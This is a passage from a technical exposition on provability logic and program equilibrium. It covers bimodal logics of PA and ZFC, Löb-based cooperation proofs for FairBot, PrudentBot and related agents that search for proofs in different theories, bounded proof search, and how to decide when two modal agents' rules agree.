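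The PA agent loses little by its failure in this example. The predictor considers only what its own version would do in the original problem, so it forecasts one-boxing whatever the agent's default is. A default of one box pays 1,000,000, and a default of both pays 1,001,000. The much larger loss described earlier occurs when the prediction follows the agent's choice, as it does when `agent2()` runs a useless search and then calls `agent()`.

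With proof budgets, incompleteness no longer prevents either theory from proving the outputs, but the two directions still differ. ZFC can use the truth of PA's theorems and a few facts about the code to prove that the PA version returns 1. The obvious PA proof about the ZFC version has to rule out misleading ZFC proofs within the budget. Pudlák's conjecture about finite consistency statements suggests that such PA proofs get long very quickly as the budget grows.

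### Carlson's logic of PA and ZF

Most of the reasoning above uses only a few general principles about □ and △. These belong to a modal logic whose formulas are built from variables for sentences, the usual logical connectives, a symbol ⊥ for contradiction, and the two operators. With □ alone, the logic is the same for nearly all reasonable theories. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, regard this as a drawback because the logic cannot express most of the interesting differences between theories. The logic can express more when it has both operators.

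Carlson found the logic of PA and ZF and published it in *Modal logics with several operators and provability interpretations* (1986). Franco Montagna found the same logic independently, with a different interpretation in mind. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has these axioms:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), and the same for △. Each theory's theorems are closed under logical steps.
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ, and the same for △. This is Löb's theorem as a statement inside arithmetic, which Löb himself proved in PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.
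- □φ → △□φ and △φ → □△φ. If either theory has a proof, the other can verify that it does.
- △(□φ → φ). ZF proves the local reflection principle for PA.

The logic also has a rule that if it proves φ, it proves □φ and △φ. The axioms already imply that ZF proves every theorem of PA. From □φ, the third axiom gives △□φ. The last axiom gives △(□φ → φ), and together these give △φ.

Carlson's theorem states that this logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. The logic is decidable, so a program can determine whether this holds for any given formula, even though no program can decide in general which sentences PA proves.

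Japaridze and de Jongh report that any two sound theories have exactly this logic if the second proves the local reflection principle for the first. ZFC can therefore replace ZF, and PA+1 can replace PA. An agent reasoning in PA+1 can prove more than one reasoning in PA, but the same general laws relate it to its ZFC copy.

The question whether `pa_agent()` and `zfc_agent()` match is itself a formula of this logic. Adding Con(S) to S produces a contradiction exactly if S proves its own inconsistency. In symbols, the PA version returns 2 exactly if ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥, and the ZFC version exactly if ¬△⊥ ∧ △△⊥. Let E be the statement that the versions return the same action:

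E: (¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥) ↔ (¬△⊥ ∧ △△⊥).

The logic can derive what would follow if ZFC proved E:

1. The reflection axiom with ⊥ for φ gives △(□⊥ → ⊥). With □⊥ for φ it gives △(□□⊥ → □⊥). ZFC therefore proves ¬□□⊥, which makes the left side of E false.
2. If ZFC proves E, it then proves that the right side is false too, which means △(△△⊥ → △⊥).
3. Löb's axiom for △, with △⊥ for φ, turns this into △△⊥.

So the logic proves △E → △△⊥, which means that if ZFC proves that the two versions match, it also proves its own inconsistency. The converse also holds, because a theory that proves △⊥ also proves that both sides of E are false. If ZFC is sound, it does not prove its own inconsistency, so it does not prove E. The earlier result therefore follows from symbol manipulation alone.

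Proof systems suited to automatic search for such derivations are recent. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) presents the first unlabelled ones for two-theory logics, meaning systems that work with the formulas themselves and need no extra labels for possible worlds. The only earlier exception it mentions is a labelled system for a weaker logic.

### When the second theory only adds a consistency axiom

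An agent in PA may lack ZFC's axioms but accept that ZFC is consistent. Beklemishev worked out the logic for such pairs of theories in *On bimodal logics of provability*, and Japaridze and de Jongh give PA and PA + Con(ZF) as an example. If △ refers to PA + Con(ZF), the local reflection axiom no longer holds. A sequence of weaker axioms, △¬□⊥, △¬□□⊥ and so on, replaces it. These express that PA + Con(ZF) proves each iterated consistency statement for PA. The second of these is all an agent needs to prove `pa_agent()==1`.

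Another axiom of this logic is △φ → □(△⊥ ∨ φ). If the larger theory proves a statement, PA proves that the statement holds unless the larger theory is inconsistent. This works because the added axiom, Con(ZF), is a universal claim whose instances PA can check. If it were false, some number would encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and PA would verify this and so refute the axiom.

The same kind of reasoning shows that a PA agent with Con(ZFC) as an added axiom recognizes every copy that a ZFC agent recognizes, including `f_pa`, as long as PA proves that both policies always halt. Suppose ZFC proves that two such policies are the same. PA proves that this ZFC proof exists. PA also proves that if the policies differed on some input, computing their outputs would give a ZFC proof of the difference, making ZFC inconsistent. Con(ZFC) rules this out, so the agent concludes that the policies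 are the same without using any set theory.

PA + Con(ZFC) does not prove all of ZFC's theorems about numbers. For example, ZFC proves that if PA proves that ZFC is inconsistent, then ZFC is inconsistent. If PA + Con(ZFC) proved this too, it could use its axiom Con(ZFC) to prove that PA does not refute Con(ZFC), which means that PA + Con(ZFC) is consistent. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

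### Theories that are the same without a proof

The weakest logic for two theories, called CS after Carlson and Craig Smoryński, is Carlson's list of axioms without the reflection axiom. According to *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2025), every two-theory logic contains CS, for a class of theories that includes PA, ZF and PA + Con(PA). The axioms of CS express only that each theory can verify the other's proofs, not that either theory contains the other.

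Japaridze and de Jongh describe a surprising case, in which Beklemishev constructed two arithmetical formulas that both express provability in PA and whose joint logic is exactly CS. If two agents each used one of these formulas to decide what counts as a proof, they would have the same theorems, but PA would not prove the general law that whatever one proves, the other proves too. The construction relies on elaborate self-reference, and nobody has found a natural pair of theories with this logic.

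Jeřábek studied a less artificial example, Petr Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory (AST). AST has two collections of natural numbers, one containing only finite numbers and a larger one that also contains numbers that are infinite by the standards of the first. The arithmetic sentences AST proves about the larger collection are exactly the theorems of PA. PA can prove that all its theorems are provable in AST for the larger collection, but neither PA nor AST can prove that AST proves nothing more about it. For an individual sentence φ, AST proves "if AST proves φ of the larger collection, then PA proves φ" only when PA does prove φ.

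A FairBot that takes its theorems from this reading of AST would therefore make the same moves as the PA version against all opponents that treat them alike, but neither theory proves this. Even against an unconditional defector, AST would have to prove its own consistency to show that the moves match. Two theories, like two programs, can thus be the same without being provably the same, and agents that search them for proofs can act identically without this being provable.

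### Theories that contradict each other

Agents whose axioms contradict each other can also provably behave identically. The continuum hypothesis, CH, says that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed that it cannot prove CH either. So if ZFC is consistent, ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are both consistent, but neither contains the other.

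Beklemishev's *Bimodal logics for extensions of arithmetical theories* (1996) gives axioms and decision procedures for ZFC paired with ZFC + CH, and for ZFC paired with ZFC + ¬CH. In each pair, the second theory contains the first, and the variables may stand for sentences about sets. According to Japaridze and de Jongh, the characteristic axiom for extensions of this type is △B → □B, where □ means provable in the smaller theory, △ means provable in the larger one, and B is any combination of statements about what the two theories prove. The larger theory therefore has no new theorems of the form B, though it may have new theorems about sets.

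Adding CH or its negation to ZFC doesn't let it prove any new theorems about the natural numbers. This is because Gödel's method restricts any universe of sets to one in which CH is true, Cohen's method in effect extends it to one in which CH is false, and both leave the natural numbers unchanged. The methods also give mechanical ways to convert a proof that uses CH or its negation into one that uses only ZFC, and PA can verify that these conversions work.

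Suppose, then, that one FairBot reasons in ZFC + CH and another in ZFC + ¬CH. They make the same move against every opponent that treats them alike, and PA proves this. Against the unconditional defector, the claim that the moves match is the claim that the two theories are either both consistent or both inconsistent, and PA proves that too. The two corresponding versions of Slepnev's agent also return the same action in Newcomb's problem, because the formula that determines each one's output mentions only consistency and provable inconsistency. (This application to agents does not come from Beklemishev.)

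Whether two agents can prove that they match doesn't depend on whether their axioms are compatible. PA and ZFC never contradict each other about numbers, yet neither proves that the two FairBots make the same move against a defector. PA does prove this for FairBots that use ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH, even though those theories contradict each other. With a proof budget, the agreement can still fail near the limit, because converting a proof from one theory to the other makes it longer, so a proof may fit within one agent's budget but not the other's.

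## Can two agents cooperate without proving that they are the same?

Two programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without proving that they are copies, and even without being copies. Each needs only a proof about the game they are playing. Equivalent programs must give the same output against every opponent, so proving that two outputs match in a single game is usually easier, and is sometimes possible when equivalence can't be proved.

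In 2010, Slepnev posed a puzzle about such a claim, asking what the programs A and B described earlier return when they meet. Each returns 1 (cooperate) if it proves that their outputs match and 0 otherwise, and they may differ in both their proof systems and their length limits. The puzzle formalizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that an agent cooperate if and only if it expects the other player to cooperate if and only if the agent does. Until then, the only known way to do this was for identical programs to reason from their symmetry.

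If A and B share a proof system and a search limit, they look for the same proof, so either both find it or neither does. Their outputs match in both cases. This argument is itself a short proof that the outputs match, so both programs find it and return 1.

If the proof systems differ, one search might succeed where the other fails, so the argument that both programs return 1 needs Löb's theorem. The argument ignores the length limits and assumes that both systems include PA. If PA proved that the outputs match, both programs would find the proof and return 1, so the outputs would match. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the outputs match, they match". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they match, and both programs return 1.

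A's rule is FairBot's rule in another form. According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, if PA proves that a player follows one of the two rules in a given match, it also proves that the player follows the other.

### FairBot against itself

FairBot cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. As before, □ means "PA proves" and △ means "ZFC proves". The programs use a halting oracle, so proof length doesn't matter yet.

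When FairBot meets itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. If both defect, there is no proof of cooperation to find, which is why they defect. Barasz and colleagues give a proof, due to Slepnev, that they cooperate. Let c be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot:

1. By FairBot's code, a proof of c makes FairBot cooperate, so PA ⊢ □c → c.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ c.
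3. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The outcome depends on whether the program looks for a proof of cooperation or of defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies the reverse of FairBot, a program called CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") that defects if it proves that its opponent defects and cooperates otherwise. The same three steps, with defection in place of cooperation, show that CUPOD defects against itself, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot.

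Step 1 uses the fact that both players are the same program. Barasz and colleagues also give a version that doesn't. Let a say that one FairBot cooperates with the other, and let b say that the other cooperates in return:

1. PA ⊢ □a → b and PA ⊢ □b → a, by the two source codes.
2. PA ⊢ (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b), by combining the two.
3. PA ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
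4. PA ⊢ □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ a ∧ b, by Löb's theorem.

The proof in PA does not compare the two programs, so one could be written in C++ and the other in Python. That difference would make two CliqueBots defect.

### Hidden copies of FairBot

FairBot can also cooperate with copies that PA cannot recognize. The following example applies the construction of `f_pa` to FairBot and does not come from the literature:

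```
def fair_pa(n):
    if n encodes a PA proof of "0 = 1": return other(fairbot(n))
    return fairbot(n)
```

PA cannot prove that `fair_pa` and `fairbot` are equivalent. But in a match between them, `fair_pa` receives only one input, the source code of `fairbot`. PA can check that this code is not a proof of 0 = 1, and it has proved that `fairbot` cooperates with itself. PA therefore proves that `fair_pa` cooperates with `fairbot`, so `fairbot` cooperates in return and both get 2.

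The same goes for a FairBot that runs a Goodstein sequence before it answers. PA cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, but it can prove that the sequence starting from any particular source code ends.

FairBot can still defect against a copy of itself if the copy's move in their match depends on something PA cannot prove. Suppose a program first uses the oracle to check whether PA proves 0 = 1, defects if the answer is yes, and runs `fairbot` otherwise. The answer is no, so the program always acts as `fairbot` does. But a PA proof that it cooperates with `fairbot` would also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove, so `fairbot` finds no such proof and defects. The copy runs `fairbot` on `fairbot`, so it cooperates and gets 0.

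### One FairBot in PA and one in ZFC

FairBots that reason in PA and in ZFC are not copies, since some opponents lead them to make different moves. Yet they cooperate with each other. Let p say that the PA version cooperates with the ZFC version, and q that the ZFC version cooperates with the PA version. Their codes give

p ↔ □q and q ↔ △p.

PA can then reason as follows:

1. □p → △p, because ZFC proves every theorem of PA.
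2. □p → q, from step 1 and the ZFC version's code.
3. □□p → □q, because PA has proved step 2 and its theorems are closed under logical steps.
4. □p → □□p, because the existence of a proof is a halting statement.
5. □p → p, since steps 4 and 3 lead from □p to □q, and the PA version's code leads from □q to p.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves p. ZFC therefore proves p too, so the ZFC version cooperates. PA can verify that ZFC proves p, so PA proves q, and the PA version also cooperates.

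This proof relates the two theories only in step 1, where PA has to prove that its theorems are also theorems of ZFC. PA doesn't have to prove that ZFC is consistent or that ZFC's theorems are true, and the argument doesn't use the fact that ZFC proves PA consistent.

Neither FairBot's theory has to contain the other's. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that some base theory satisfies Löb's theorem, that each FairBot's theory proves everything the base theory proves, and that the base theory can prove this. Their example pairs PA+1 with PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the two-program proof works with PA as the base.

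Such a FairBot cooperates but is no longer safe from defectors. Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible, but a FairBot is protected only if its axioms are sound. A hypothetical opponent could ask the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1 and cooperate only if it does. The FairBot with the false axiom proves that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent defects and gets 3.

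The base theory can also be much weaker than PA, which helps when one of the axiom lists is in disguise. Suppose a FairBot's code lists the axioms of PA one by one but stops if it ever comes across a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the list is complete, but PA can't prove that. An ordinary FairBot cooperates with this one all the same. A finite part of PA has enough induction for Löb's theorem, and that part can check that its own few axioms are on the list. (This example is also made up.)

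### Where PrudentBots fail to cooperate

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no opponent can exploit it if PA is sound.

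The second test has to use a stronger theory than PA. As before, FairBot defects against an unconditional defector if and only if PA is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot therefore has to prove Con(PA), which is possible in PA+1 but not in PA. The same holds when PrudentBot tests another PrudentBot.

This makes PrudentBots sensitive to each other's axioms in a way that FairBots are not. Write (m, n) for a PrudentBot that uses PA+m for the first test and PA+n for the second, with PA+0 standing for PA. The original is (0, 1). Whether (m, n) and (m′, n′) cooperate depends on the following steps:

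1. The second program cooperates with a defector only if PA+m′ proves a falsehood about that defector. The statement that it defects is therefore equivalent to Con(PA+m′).
2. PA+n proves Con(PA+m′) exactly if n is greater than m′. The first program's second test therefore succeeds exactly if n > m′.
3. By the same reasoning, the second program's second test succeeds exactly if n′ > m.
4. If both succeed, PA can verify that they do. Each program then cooperates exactly if it proves that the other does, and the argument for two FairBots shows that both cooperate.
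5. If one of these tests fails, that program defects. The other program's axioms are sound, so it can't prove that its opponent cooperates, and it defects too.

In other words, each program's stronger theory has to prove the consistency of the theory that the other uses to prove cooperation.

| First PrudentBot | Second PrudentBot | n > m′? | n′ > m? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 > 0, yes | 1 > 0, yes | Both cooperate |
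| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 > 1, no | 2 > 0, yes | Both defect |
| (0, 100) | (0, 1) | 100 > 0, yes | 1 > 0, yes | Both cooperate |
| (0, 100) | (99, 1000) | 100 > 99, yes | 1000 > 0, yes | Both cooperate |
| (0, 100) | (100, 1000) | 100 > 100, no | 1000 > 0, yes | Both defect |

The original PrudentBot and (1, 2) each get 1, although (1, 2) only adds one consistency axiom to each test. A designer can avoid most such failures by using PA for the first test and a much stronger theory for the second. Barasz and colleagues note that this lets the program cooperate with more partners without making it less safe. If the second test uses ZFC, partners that prove cooperation in PA+m pass it for any m, because ZFC proves these theories consistent.

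Using ZFC in a partner's first test is more of a problem. When the original PrudentBot plays the ZFC version of FairBot, both defect, because PrudentBot would have to prove in PA+1 that ZFC is consistent, and PA+1 can't prove that. The PA version of FairBot would have scored 2 against PrudentBot. A program that reasons from stronger axioms can thus lose a partner, because the partner can no longer prove that the program would punish a defector.

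An agent described in a comment under *Yet More Modal Combat* shares this weakness with PrudentBot. Its cooperation depends on a theory W failing to prove something, so it can cooperate with a FairBot only if the FairBot's theory proves that W is consistent.

### Groups that reason in several theories

Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* extends cooperation to groups whose members may all use different theories. It replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor:

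If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates", and the group is called trustworthy if □x → x holds, so that it cooperates whenever it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, by ordinary logic.
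2. □x → □(□x → x). If it verifies that it cooperates, it can verify that it is trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 has a proof. The group verifies that it is trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

These lines assume only that □φ holds whenever φ has been proved, and that □ψ follows from □φ and □(φ → ψ). The usual proof of Löb's theorem also needs a self-referential sentence and the principle □φ → □□φ. By Critch's count, a proof of group cooperation takes about 18 lines if it starts by proving Löb's theorem and about six if it uses Payor's lemma.

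Now take three agents A, B and C, each with a theory that extends PA. Let E say that all three cooperate, and let □_E φ say that all three theories prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □_E E → E. If all three theories prove this, then all three agents cooperate, which gives

□_E(□_E E → E) → E.

This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x and □_E in place of □, so everyone cooperates. The lemma applies because □_E has both required properties, even though □_E combines three theories that might contradict one another.

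A reader of Critch's post noticed that □_E E → E also holds if E has no common proof, so an agent that could prove there was no such proof would cooperate for that reason alone. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, a theory can never prove that something is unprovable in the theory itself. This answer works for agents that share a theory but fails for mixed groups, as a short calculation (not in the post) shows.

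Suppose one member reasons in ZFC and another in PA, and let E be the statement that everyone cooperates. Any common proof of E is then a PA proof, and ZFC proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in PA. So ZFC proves □_E E → E whatever the other members do, and the ZFC member always cooperates, even if the supposed PA reasoner always defects. To avoid this, each member could require that all the theories prove □_E E → E, instead of just its own. Payor's lemma still applies. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the implication only if it proves E, so with sound axioms no member cooperates with a defector.

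### What a proof budget has to cover

Real programs have no oracle and have to stop searching for a proof at some point. The notation □_k φ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Löb's theorem does not carry over unchanged to □_k, because PA proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ, including "FairBot defects against itself". If φ has a proof that short, PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, checking every string of up to k characters gives a proof in PA that □_k φ is false, and the implication again follows. A bounded version of the theorem has to account for the length of the implication's proof.

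Critch (2016) does this with statements φ(k) that contain the budget as a variable. Let h(m) be the number of characters PA needs to verify that a given proof of m characters exists. The theorem has two conditions:

- PA has a single proof, covering all large k, that □_{f(k)} φ(k) → φ(k).
- The budget f(k) eventually exceeds h(c · log k) for every constant c.

Then PA proves φ(k) for all large k. In outline, the argument runs like this:

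1. Let g(k) be a constant multiple of log k. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then φ(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. PA can verify that the proof exists in about h(g(k)) characters. Combining the two gives a proof of φ(k) that fits in the budget f(k), so by the first condition φ(k) is true.
3. Step 2 proves ψ(k) for all large k at once. To get a proof for one particular k, PA only has to write down k, which takes about log k digits. The result fits within g(k) characters if the constant is large enough.
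4. PA can verify step 3 as well, so the condition inside ψ(k) holds and φ(k) follows.

Critch and colleagues call a FairBot with budget k "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It satisfies the first condition with f(k) = k, because a proof of at most k characters that it cooperates makes it cooperate, for any k. The second condition also holds, because h grows at most polynomially in ordinary proof systems and log k is tiny compared with k. Two such FairBots therefore cooperate once k is large enough.

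This is consistent with the earlier result that Slepnev's agent cannot prove its own action with any budget to spare, because the two programs use such a proof differently. Slepnev's agent could turn it into a proof that the other action yields a billion, and would then take the other action. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of its own cooperation, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

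The budgets don't have to be equal. Critch proves that two different agents of this kind cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each allows more room for opponents with longer code. The extra room is needed because a proof about a program has to include or describe its code. If two FairBots have budgets of 10⁹ and 10¹² characters, the difference adds only a few digits to the code that has to be described. If one of them reasons in ZFC, it also needs room to translate the PA proof into a proof about sets.

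A proof budget that is too small changes the outcome even in trivial games. In an example by Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD limited to proofs of 10 characters cooperates with an unconditional defector, because no proof of the opponent's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

Critch also expects Payor's lemma to have a bounded version, but has stated it only roughly, in a comment under the post on modal fixpoint cooperation.

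### DupocBot, CupodBot and failed searches

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled this for a specific proof system S and called the programs DupocBot and CupodBot. S adds to PA one symbol for cooperation, one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

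Exchanging cooperation and defection also turns DupocBot into CupodBot. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. If they have the same budget, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have proved, falsely, that it cooperates. S is sound, so both searches fail. Whatever that budget is, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

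The Lean formalization of this and their other results has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language models wrote most of it, but that doesn't affect its reliability, because Lean checks every proof. It defines S, proof length, and how programs run, and includes the outcome of each match as a theorem.

For some pairs, the theorem leaves the outcome dependent on an open question about proof length. One example is CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because the statement it tries to prove is false. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this within its own budget k, which means proving that CupodTrollBot's search of the same length fails.

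Some programs defect even though no proof of this fits within the budget. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would contain a proof of a false statement. No such proof therefore exists within the budget, and the program defects.

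If DupocBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S also has a proof, only slightly longer than k, that S contains no contradiction of length about k. Nobody knows whether such short consistency proofs exist. The known lower bound on their length doesn't rule them out, and the known upper bound is a polynomial, which is too weak to guarantee them. If DupocBot finds the proof of cooperation, both players get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

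Duclaux and colleagues give all their programs the same proof system. Giving DupocBot a different one would resolve this match, though the argument for this is not in their paper. Suppose DupocBot searches for proofs in S with Con(S) as an extra axiom, while CupodTrollBot still uses S. S can prove that DupocBot's source code differs from CupodBot's by comparing the two. If S also proved that the codes were identical, it would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out. CupodTrollBot's search therefore fails, and it cooperates. DupocBot's proof of this needs room only for the source codes, the digits of k and a few routine steps, so for large k DupocBot finds it and cooperates as well.

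## For which simple agents can provable and actual sameness both be computed?

FairBot and PrudentBot have no limit on their proof search, and they base their moves only on what PA, or PA+1, proves about the opponent. For rules of this type, a computer can determine whether two rules always give the same verdict and whether PA can prove that they do. No program can answer either question for arbitrary agents.

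### Agents described by a formula

Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if a formula built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives describes when it cooperates. The formula may mention the opponent's move against the agent and its moves against certain simpler modal agents, but only inside a □, because the agent acts only on what PA proves. Let P say that the agent cooperates, Q that its opponent cooperates with it, and D that the opponent cooperates with an unconditional defector. Then the two rules are:

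- FairBot: P ↔ □Q.
- PrudentBot: P ↔ □Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬D).

The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses that PA+1 proves ¬D, since ¬□⊥ is Con(PA).

Barasz and colleagues prove that the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas. Rice's theorem concerns tests that take any program as input, so it doesn't apply to a test that compares these formulas. But someone has to supply the formulas, because no program can always tell from source code alone whether an agent follows FairBot's rule. The tournament in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* avoids this difficulty by giving each player a description of its opponent in provability logic instead of source code.

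A modal agent must provably follow its formula against each opponent, but PA may use a separate proof for each one. This matters for `fair_pa`, because PA can prove that it acts like `fairbot` against each particular opponent, but not that it does so against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues call such agents behaviorally equivalent and prove that every modal agent treats behaviorally equivalent opponents alike, so no modal agent can distinguish `fair_pa` from `fairbot`. CliqueBot, which defects against a rewritten version of itself, isn't modal.

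### What PA can prove about its own proofs

The logic of these formulas is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has two of the axioms in Carlson's logic, □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and Löb's axiom □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules are to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A from a theorem A. The principle □A → □□A follows from the axioms and rules.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. So a program that decides GL also decides what PA can prove about these rules, whichever opponent Q refers to.

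Such a program can work with Kripke models, which are small diagrams of finitely many points, called worlds, with arrows between them. The arrows never form a loop, and if one leads from u to v and another from v to w, there is also one from u to w. Each variable is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. Every formula of the form □A is therefore true at a world with no outgoing arrows, even □⊥. GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every world of every such model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, searching trees of limited depth is enough to find a counterexample if there is one. Solovay's proof turns the counterexample into sentences of arithmetic that, when substituted for the variables, make the formula unprovable in PA.

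The search needs memory polynomial in the formula's length, but every known method can take exponential time. GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that this holds even for formulas with one variable, so comparing rules that mention only Q can be hard. But the outcome of a match is a formula without variables, which a computer can decide in polynomial time. The formulas of interest also tend to be short. *A primer on provability logic* reports that a program by Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff was fast enough to check the matches in their joint paper.

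### What is true about PA's proofs

If PA is sound, □A → A is true for every sentence A, but by Löb's theorem PA proves □A → A only when PA proves A. A second logic, GLS, starts from the theorems of GL and every formula of the form □A → A, and its only rule infers B from A and A → B. By Solovay's second theorem, GLS proves a formula exactly when every replacement of its variables gives a true sentence.

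*Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (Onoprienko and Vereshchagin, 2026) uses an example to explain why GLS omits the rule that infers □A from A. GLS proves □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. With the rule, it would also prove □(□⊥ → ⊥), the false statement that PA proves its own consistency.

GLS is decidable too, because testing a formula in GLS reduces to testing one in GL. Kashima and Kato (2022) describe the reduction in *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic*. GLS proves a formula exactly when GL proves that the implications □B → B, taken for every part of the formula that has the form □B, together imply the formula.

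Two rules φ and ψ can now be compared in two steps:

1. Test φ ↔ ψ in GL. If GL proves it, PA can prove for every Q that the rules agree.
2. If GL doesn't prove it, test it in GLS. If GLS proves it, the rules agree for every Q, but for some Q PA can't prove this. Otherwise, there is a Q for which they disagree.

### Three formulas for the same agent

Three differently written rules turn out to be FairBot's:

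- FairBot's own rule, P ↔ □Q.
- Slepnev's rule from *AI cooperation in practice*, P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). The agent cooperates if it proves that both moves match.
- Payor's rule, P ↔ □(□P → Q). The agent cooperates if it proves that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's.

The last two define P in terms of P, so they work like equations with an unknown. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in 1975 that such an equation has a solution that doesn't contain P whenever P appears only inside boxes. The solution is unique in that GL proves any two solutions equivalent.

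Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose R and S both solve the equation. They appear in it only inside boxes, so if PA proves them equivalent, swapping them doesn't change the formula's truth value. This gives □(R ↔ S) → (R ↔ S), so R ↔ S by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues extend this to arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, including the sentence that a particular program cooperates.

To show that Slepnev's agent is FairBot, it is therefore enough to check that □Q solves Slepnev's equation, which means proving □Q ↔ □(□Q ↔ Q):

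1. Assume □Q. Then □□Q also holds. PA proves both Q and □Q, so it proves that they are equivalent.
2. Assume □(□Q ↔ Q). Then □(□Q → Q) holds, and Löb's axiom gives □Q.

For Payor's rule, we need to check □Q ↔ □(□□Q → Q). If PA proves Q, it also proves □□Q → Q. Conversely, PA proves □Q → □□Q, so □(□□Q → Q) implies □(□Q → Q), and Löb's axiom again gives □Q.

This equivalence is easy to overlook. In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented Payor's rule as a different and more promising FairBot, because its proof of self-cooperation went only two worlds deep in a Kripke model, compared with four for the original. In July, the same writer published "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". The two rules provably give the same verdict, even though their proofs differ in length.

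### A rule that agrees only in truth

A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* gives the rule P ↔ □□Q, which has one more box than FairBot's. An agent with this rule, called DoubleBot here, cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

The conditions □Q and □□Q have the same truth value for every Q. If PA proves Q, it can check the proof, so □□Q holds. If PA proves □Q, then □Q is true because PA is sound. This second step is □A → A with □Q in place of A, which GLS proves.

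GL does not prove □□Q → □Q. A counterexample is a model with two worlds, 0 and 1, where the only arrow goes from 1 to 0 and Q is false at 0. No arrows leave world 0, so □Q is true there, which makes □□Q true at 1. But □Q is false at 1, because Q is false at 0. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □□Q → □Q only if it proves □Q, and since PA is sound, Q then has a proof. So PA can prove that the two conditions agree only for opponents it already proves to cooperate.

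PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against DoubleBot. Its second test makes the difference:

1. PA proves that an unconditional defector never cooperates. Against it, Q is therefore equivalent to ⊥, so FairBot cooperates exactly if □⊥ and DoubleBot exactly if □□⊥.
2. As before, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, so FairBot passes the test and the two cooperate.
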